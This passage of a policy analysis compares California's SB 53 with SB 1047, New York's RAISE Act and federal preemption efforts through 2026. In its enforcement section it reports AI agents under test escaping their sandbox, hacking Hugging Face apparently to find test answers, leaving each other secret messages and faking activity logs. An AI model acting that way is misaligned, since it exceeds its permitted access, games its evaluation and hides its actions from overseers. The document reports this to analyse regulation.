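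- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

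Only the attorney general can seek fines, which may reach $1 million per violation. Large developers face fines if they fail to publish a required document, mislead the public about their risks, don't report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in that these fines don't require anyone to have been harmed. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the Act sets no fine for ignoring them.

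### The amendments of September 2025

Wiener made the last large changes on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly voted. The Assembly's floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025) lists thirteen changes, nearly all of which loosened the bill.

The first change removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and put nothing in their place. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, so Wiener had already given auditors four more years to prepare. If nobody was yet qualified to audit a frontier developer, a later date or a smaller role for auditors would have addressed that. Of all the cuts, this one fits the working group's advice least well.

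Three amendments narrowed the bill's coverage. Wiener raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. He also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, which the Legislature can adopt only by passing a new law.

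The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet, objected that the bill's revenue threshold let small developers off. They quoted the working group's warning against "customary developer-level metrics", meaning measures of a company's size. The group's example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly influential model with a small organisation. But a page earlier in the group's report, Bommasani and colleagues had accepted that a revenue threshold may be appropriate when legislators want to protect start-ups, and the Act's findings mention sparing smaller companies. Smaller developers above the compute threshold also keep some duties, including incident reporting. Although the associations wanted the law to cover more companies, they also asked in the same letter for a 60-day period to correct violations, more flexible incident deadlines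 and lighter penalties.

Two changes affected what companies publish. The bill's "safety and security protocols" became "frontier AI frameworks", which only large developers need, and the disclosure rules became simpler. Risk assessments of models in internal use moved from public reports to the confidential summaries for Cal OES. The associations still objected to these summaries, citing the working group's advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities with care. But that advice was about publication, and the group thought companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government kept it secure.

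Some amendments look more like corrections. One merged the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". Another excluded falls in share value, lawful federal activity and risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form. A third exempted false statements developers made reasonably and in good faith. A company that misreads a test result in good faith has not deceived anyone, and fining it would give it a reason to disclose less.

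SB 53 cut more from the duty to report incidents. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm, a condition that would matter within a year. Contractors also lost whistleblower protection, although some may see the same problems as employees. The working group had left open whether to cover contractors, because wider protection increases accountability but costs more.

Another amendment bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so developers don't face different local rules across the state.

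The remaining amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Because the limit applies to each violation, a developer could owe more for several breaches, but the Act doesn't specify how to count them. For example, leaving a framework unpublished for a year could count as one violation or many.

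SB 53 penalizes secrecy more readily than SB 1047 would have, but its fines for disasters are much smaller. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model and then breaks its own safety plan. If no one is harmed and no threat is imminent, SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million, while SB 1047 would have allowed none. If the breach injures someone, SB 53's limit is still $1 million, while SB 1047 would have allowed up to $100 million for a first violation.

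At least one late change made the bill stricter. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis put the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths, but the final text sets it at 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### How SB 53 compares with SB 1047

The table sets the final text of SB 1047 beside SB 53 as enacted.

| Point | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Change |
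|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if the developer earns over $500 million | Mixed |
| Duties | Follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, release nothing with an unreasonable risk | Follow a safety framework of the developer's own design | Looser |
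| Disclosure | Publish the protocol and audit reports; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish the framework and a report on each model; send Cal OES internal-use summaries; report incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Mixed |
| Outside checking | Yearly third-party audit | None required; large developers say how far they used outside evaluators | Looser |
| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Lower fines, easier to impose |
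| Start date | Audits and fines from January 2026 | January 2026 | Little change |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general, with a state agency and an expert board setting rules for auditors | Attorney general; Cal OES receives reports | Looser |

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it picked out models by size. As the coverage row shows, SB 53 keeps the compute threshold, adds a test of the company's size, and also applies regardless of whether a model operates in a high-risk setting. Newsom signed it even though it did not address that objection. The working group's report had at least partly answered his complaint about missing evidence, but the biggest change from SB 1047 was in how much the law required.

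### A weakened bill or a better-founded law

Winshell (2025) argues in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying weakened SB 53 and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. In the working group's terms, the complaint is that California kept the trust but not the verification. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require an auditor's report that the attorney general could demand. It requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their documents for five years but doesn't explicitly give the attorney general access to them. The state can still learn of a breach from whistleblowers, news reports or subpoenas issued under its general powers, but no outsider has a regular right to compare what a company does with what it has published.

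Anthropic, which had come close to supporting SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, the company said the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The bill would turn into law what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did. Anthropic argued that without such a law, companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It was using the risk of a race to the bottom among companies as an argument for regulation. The company also had an interest in rules that matched its existing practice and bound its rivals.

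Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 became law. The Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May 2025, before the final report. The amended bill passed the Assembly 45–7 in September and then the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener told KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 but stricter than the law that developers faced in December 2025.

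The working group's report can explain why Wiener turned to disclosure, but not why he dropped the audits or cut the fines by 90%. KQED attributes the softening to industry pushback, and the trade associations' September letter thanked him for recent improvements while asking for more. In the passages that the floor analysis reproduces, the associations warned of harm to innovation but did not make the usual competitiveness arguments that companies would leave California or that China would overtake it. They wrote mostly about trade secrets, duplicate whistleblower rules and fines for paperwork errors. Wiener therefore seems to have made the September cuts to keep the industry from opposing the bill and to get the governor's signature, but there is no direct evidence that fear of losing investment determined how much was cut.

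Investment did not visibly leave California after the law took effect. An August 2026 study found that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Such a large total could hide some losses, but it makes a mass departure of investment unlikely.

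### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

The leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, so a framework on a company's website is weak evidence that the law changed the company's behaviour. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. KQED cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 allows such changes if a company publishes and justifies them.

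The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks, when a watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had violated the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, Fortune (2026) reported, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A more serious test of the law came in July. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a flaw in their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision) took part. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests only days later.

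In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so the loss-of-control category did not apply. Without the condition of actual harm, a duty to report any serious loss of control would plausibly have covered the attack.

The deception category, however, requires no harm, and it is less clear that the attack falls outside it. The law exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED says the exemption covers it. According to an independent investigation that Mission Local describes, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If the exemption did not apply, whether OpenAI had to report this would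 depend on a judgment about whether it showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Snow may have been right, but the law's wording did not settle the question.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible, because the bill counted some autonomous behaviour without a user's request as a safety incident. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the bill would also have given the state a start on mandatory audits. The outside investigators in this case depended on OpenAI's permission, examined only 18 days and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so.

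The public cannot tell how many other incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and Cal OES will not publish its first anonymous totals until 2027. The attack led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, called the law "a critical first step" but wanted California to improve outside evaluation and make sure that serious incidents reach the government. Their sympathy for the law is unsurprising, because one of them, Cuéllar, had helped lead the working group and has since joined Anthropic.

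In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). By then Newsom had ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents and signed two more safety bills, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

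On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He also accuses it of stonewalling state investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

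The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, but SB 53's own enforcement clause allows only fines of up to $1 million per violation. California does not appear to have imposed any such fine before he sued.

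## New York's RAISE Act: rewritten toward California's law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is New York's frontier-model law. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it in the new year. The rewritten version is less strict than the one passed in June and close to SB 53, from which it takes much of its wording. It comes into force on 1 January 2027.

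### The bill that passed in June 2025

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, than to SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained using one of these models or its outputs (knowledge distillation), if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The duties applied to any developer that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models, whatever its revenue.

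The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. Developers had to write and implement a safety and security protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place.

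The bill prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined "deploy" to include in-house use for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house.

Developers could redact trade secrets from the published protocol, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. They had to report an incident if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

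The attorney general could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation of any of these duties, or up to $30 million for a later one, even if no one had been harmed.

Lawmakers had already removed some requirements before the bill passed. An earlier print from the New York State Senate included yearly third-party audits and protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, but neither was in the June text. California didn't remove the audits from SB 53 until September, so New York cannot have dropped its audit requirement to match California's final law.

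### Hochul's negotiation

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Hochul had months to respond because, by custom, New York lawmakers wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it, and she can leave a controversial one until the end of the year. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements. It passed in June 2023, and Hochul requested and vetoed it that December.

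Instead of vetoing a bill, Hochul could negotiate a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill after lawmakers agree to pass specified changes to it. In 2025 she vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 of the 856 bills that passed, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). The fact that she demanded changes to the RAISE Act is therefore weak evidence of unusual pressure from AI companies, and the content of her demands is more informative.

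Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She first treated it as her best offer, and legislators refused it. They eventually agreed to use California's law as the base but won back some stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline, where Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that she also pressed for much lower penalties.

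Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January, it cleared the second chamber on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment postponed the start to January 2027, so developers have had no practical need to comply with the first version.

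### What the amendment changed

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the whole June text. The new text clearly draws on California's SB 53. It repeats that law's ten framework topics, its definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident, and its opening findings list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers.

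| Point | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 | Change | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million, and some distilled from them | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if the developer earns over $500 million | Mixed | Same |
| Duties | Follow a safety protocol, install safeguards, deploy nothing with an unreasonable risk | Follow a safety framework of the developer's own design | Looser | Slightly stricter |
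| Disclosure | Publish the protocol; show officials a nearly complete copy; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish the framework and a report on each model; summarise in-house risks every three months; report a narrower set of incidents in 72 hours | Mixed | Faster incident reports |
| Outside checking | None required | None required; large developers say how far they used outside evaluators | Little change | Same |
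| Liability and penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Looser | Higher for repeat violations |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 | Later | One year later |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new specialist office | Tighter | Stricter |

The new coverage test matters most for developers with large investments and small sales. The June bill would have applied in full to a start-up that had spent $300 million training a frontier model but had not yet sold anything. Under the amended law, that start-up would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it for failing to do so. City & State New York notes that the June test would also have reached developers in countries such as China, where companies tend to have lower revenue. The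 amended law does, however, cover models that cost less than $100 million to train, which the June bill mostly left out.

The 72-hour deadline is a smaller victory for the sponsors than it first appears, because the amendment also adopted SB 53's rule that stolen weights and loss of control must be reported only if they cause death or injury. In 2025, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" and praised the New York bill for covering them. New York has now adopted the wording under which a California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its models' 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The June bill would plausibly have required a report, because it covered autonomous behaviour and failed controls without requiring actual harm.

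A few changes made the law stricter than the June bill. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from 100 people killed or injured to more than 50, and large developers must now send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. Developers' frameworks must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas California requires developers only to describe their approach.

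The largest addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must register with it and pay its running costs, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns 5% or more. The penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. But the office can write binding rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks. It could therefore restore, without a new law, some of the disclosure that the amendment removed.

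New York's version is also weaker than California's in one respect, because it has no whistleblower clause. That makes it hard to fully accept Gounardes's claim, quoted in City & State New York, that the state had passed "the strongest law in the country".

### Two arguments for alignment

Hochul's stated objection was to the bill's drafting. In her approval memorandum she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because the June bill did not define an unreasonable risk. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what the term meant. California's ten topics make it clearer what a developer should write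 about, but they do not define an acceptable risk. The amendment deleted the vague prohibition rather than clarifying it. Poor drafting also cannot explain why both maximum fines fell by 90%, because the old amounts were specific.

The technology industry also lobbied for changes, and Hochul then proposed to scale the bill back, according to Ha (2025) in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. On the day she signed it, Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" and thanked her for positioning the state as the home of "a vibrant AI ecosystem". In her own press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul praised both a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states and New York's leadership in AI.

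These statements contain two arguments, that a company working in several states should not have to follow different rules in each and that New York should not make itself less attractive than other places. The two arguments can support different policies. If New York and California had both adopted the June bill, their rules would have been uniform, but that would not have helped a state that wanted to compete by asking less of companies.

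The argument for uniformity explains the amended definitions well, but the other cuts less well. Two meanings of "frontier model" and two lists of required contents would have forced companies to prepare separate documents for much the same purpose. But a developer could have withheld a dangerous model to obey New York without breaking California's law, and lowering the maximum fine does not reduce duplicate paperwork. Hochul also accepted the terms that the sponsors won back, which left real differences between the two states' laws.

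The best-supported explanation for the lower fines is that Hochul wanted a law the industry could accept, and SB 53 was a ready-made one. The fines may not have been lowered to keep New York competitive. Both versions apply to models that developers build, deploy or operate in New York, so moving its headquarters out of the state would not by itself exempt a company. There is no direct evidence that a developer threatened to leave the New York market or that Hochul acted on such a threat. Companies also prefer smaller fines whatever the effect on the state's economy.

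### California's law as a ceiling

New York largely fits the California effect, since it had no frontier-model law and now has one based on California's. But accounts of the effect usually assume that the second government starts with weaker rules. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, so moving toward California's law meant loosening the bill's requirements.

One state's law can limit what later states pass, even though it doesn't bind them. Once companies comply with the first law, a second state that copies it adds little to their costs, but each requirement beyond it adds more, so companies have reason to focus their lobbying on those additions. They can describe each one as a departure from an accepted standard, and its sponsors must then defend it separately. A governor who wants to avoid a fight can offer the first state's text instead. Bores told City & State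 New York that some in the industry had treated SB 53 as a ceiling, and that the final deal had shown it was "merely a first step".

Both the companies and Bores could claim some success. California's SB 53 was the starting point for the negotiation and determined most of the outcome, but New York still set a shorter deadline and created its own regulator. Illinois has since gone further and required outside audits. California's example weakened the RAISE Act compared with the June bill, but it may also have prevented a veto. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024, and Hochul might have done the same without a moderate law to copy.

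Supporters of alignment can reply that two states with the same rules will enforce them better. If one attorney general wins an interpretation in court, the other can use it as a guide, and a company cannot easily give the two states different accounts of the same risk. New York's office may also pass incident reports to other government bodies. If it shares them with California, officials there could learn of an incident well before the 15-day deadline for reporting it to them. But both states now use the same narrow definition of an incident, so a developer with nothing to report in one will usually have nothing to report in the other.

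New York has only begun to build the means to enforce its law. Its new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee in September 2026, when Hochul announced the appointment of Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, as deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). This could provide some of the outside checking that the law does not require. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE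 Act*, 2026).

Uniform laws should also be easier to defend against the charge of creating a patchwork. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones. But aligning with California's law did not satisfy the Trump administration, which had issued an executive order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed. In September 2026, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and the country's lead in AI, and that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Identical state laws would resolve the complaint about conflict, but not the objection to strict states setting the standard for everyone else.

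## Federal attempts to override state AI rules, 2025–2026

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, so the federal government can undo a state's strict rule. California's car standards depended on a waiver that the federal government could withdraw. SB 53 needs no waiver, because Congress has never passed a law on frontier models that would displace it. Federal opponents of SB 53 therefore have to get such a law through Congress, persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already forbids SB 53, or pressure California into backing down.

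A federal law can limit state rules in two ways, as a ceiling or as a floor. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. If this rule were a ceiling, no state could demand a report within 24 hours. If it were a floor, a state could still do so, but California's 15-day deadline would stop mattering because developers would have to meet the federal one anyway. A ceiling ends the California effect on the points it covers, since no large state can then set a stricter standard for others to copy. A floor lets the effect continue, but rules may then differ between states. Congress could set a ceiling stricter than anything the states have enacted, and its effect on stringency would then depend on how well Congress kept it up to date.

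### From the moratorium to the FTC

The first attempt came in 2025, when Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced every state law aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". The House passed it, and a version then went into a Senate budget bill. Butler (2025) writes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that this version would have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI regulations. Supporters said blocking the states was necessary to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

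On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium, so it never took effect. If the Senate's version of the moratorium had passed, California would later have had to choose between federal money and enforcing SB 53. The appeal to American leadership did not persuade even a Republican Senate to block state rules without offering federal ones.

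President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered "onerous", and made states with such laws ineligible for federal broadband programme money that was not needed for building networks. In the order, he argued that these laws slowed innovation and asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome national standard".

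An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC (Electronic Privacy Information Center), made this point within days of the order. The task force can sue, but it has to convince a judge that a state law violates some other law. The funding condition can work without a judge, because a state that needs the money may give up its law to get it. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite the order.

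Federal pressure had a clearer effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, a frontier-model bill much like SB 53, with the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports. Unlike SB 53, it also required a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

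The letter had no legal force. The published line from it did not mention China or the cost of differing state laws. The White House called the bill unfixable, which left Fiefia nothing to negotiate. Utah's legislators may have had other doubts about the bill, but the sequence of events fits federal pressure better than it fits any competitiveness argument made in Utah. The federal pressure also directly interrupted the California effect, because a second state was about to consider adopting California's thresholds and deadline. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

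On 20 March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or work against a national strategy of "global AI dominance" (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States would have kept their general laws, including child and consumer protections, and control over their own use of AI. The White House opposed a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing regulators and industry standards. The framework used the competitiveness argument more openly than any other document in this series, and it offered little on frontier models to replace the state laws it would remove. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" the same day.

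The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put forward a different theory, that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. This theory does not depend on competition with China. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement setting it out. Even if finalized, the statement would only give the FTC's interpretation of the law, and courts could disagree. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

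On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic bias and not frontier models. The new law is based mainly on notices. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the 2024 act, but no court had ruled yet. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

None of these federal efforts removed a frontier-model law that a state had enacted. They succeeded against only one frontier bill, which was in a smaller state and had not yet passed, and they did so through the instrument with the least legal force.

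### The Great American AI Act draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and policymakers in Washington turned their attention to national security. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Two days after Roll Call reported the order, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan has written that she agreed because of Mythos.

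Their draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks close to SB 53's, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and made it close to a regulator.

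The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described this as "federalization" of state law. In an accompanying document, it said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would move to the federal level and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish federalization from preemption. The document also listed laws the states would lose, including a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

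Bullock judged the draft's federal part to be the best framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good because its preemption was too broad. He argued that courts would probably look at a state law's effect, not its label. He cited a case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state law about children's chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas AI law and of Colorado's new one. He also found weaknesses in what the states would get in exchange. The draft would have protected employees only when they reported breaches of federal law, and it set no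 clear consequence for a company whose auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for dialogue, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. White House support was doubtful for the opposite reason. The administration had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's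 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and section 9(b)

The draft would have needed to go through as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the ban. The bill doesn't define "new", so a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. However, the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them.

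The clause is much narrower than the June version. California's training-data law would probably survive, except for disclosures about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. General laws that don't target AI developers, including the statutes behind California's suit against OpenAI, would probably survive too. Section 9(b) also does not mention bans on releasing a dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047. A state could argue that it could still pass such a ban, but a court might find that it conflicted with the bill's federal emergency power. The July bill's preemption has no end date, however, so in that respect it restricts the states more than the June version.

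In exchange, the bill would require more of developers than SB 53 does on most points. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Stolen weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the duty would plausibly have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and sue for the fines, but their case would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

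Most duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. This test would cover heavily funded laboratories with modest sales, which SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly exempt. But the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds, so if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

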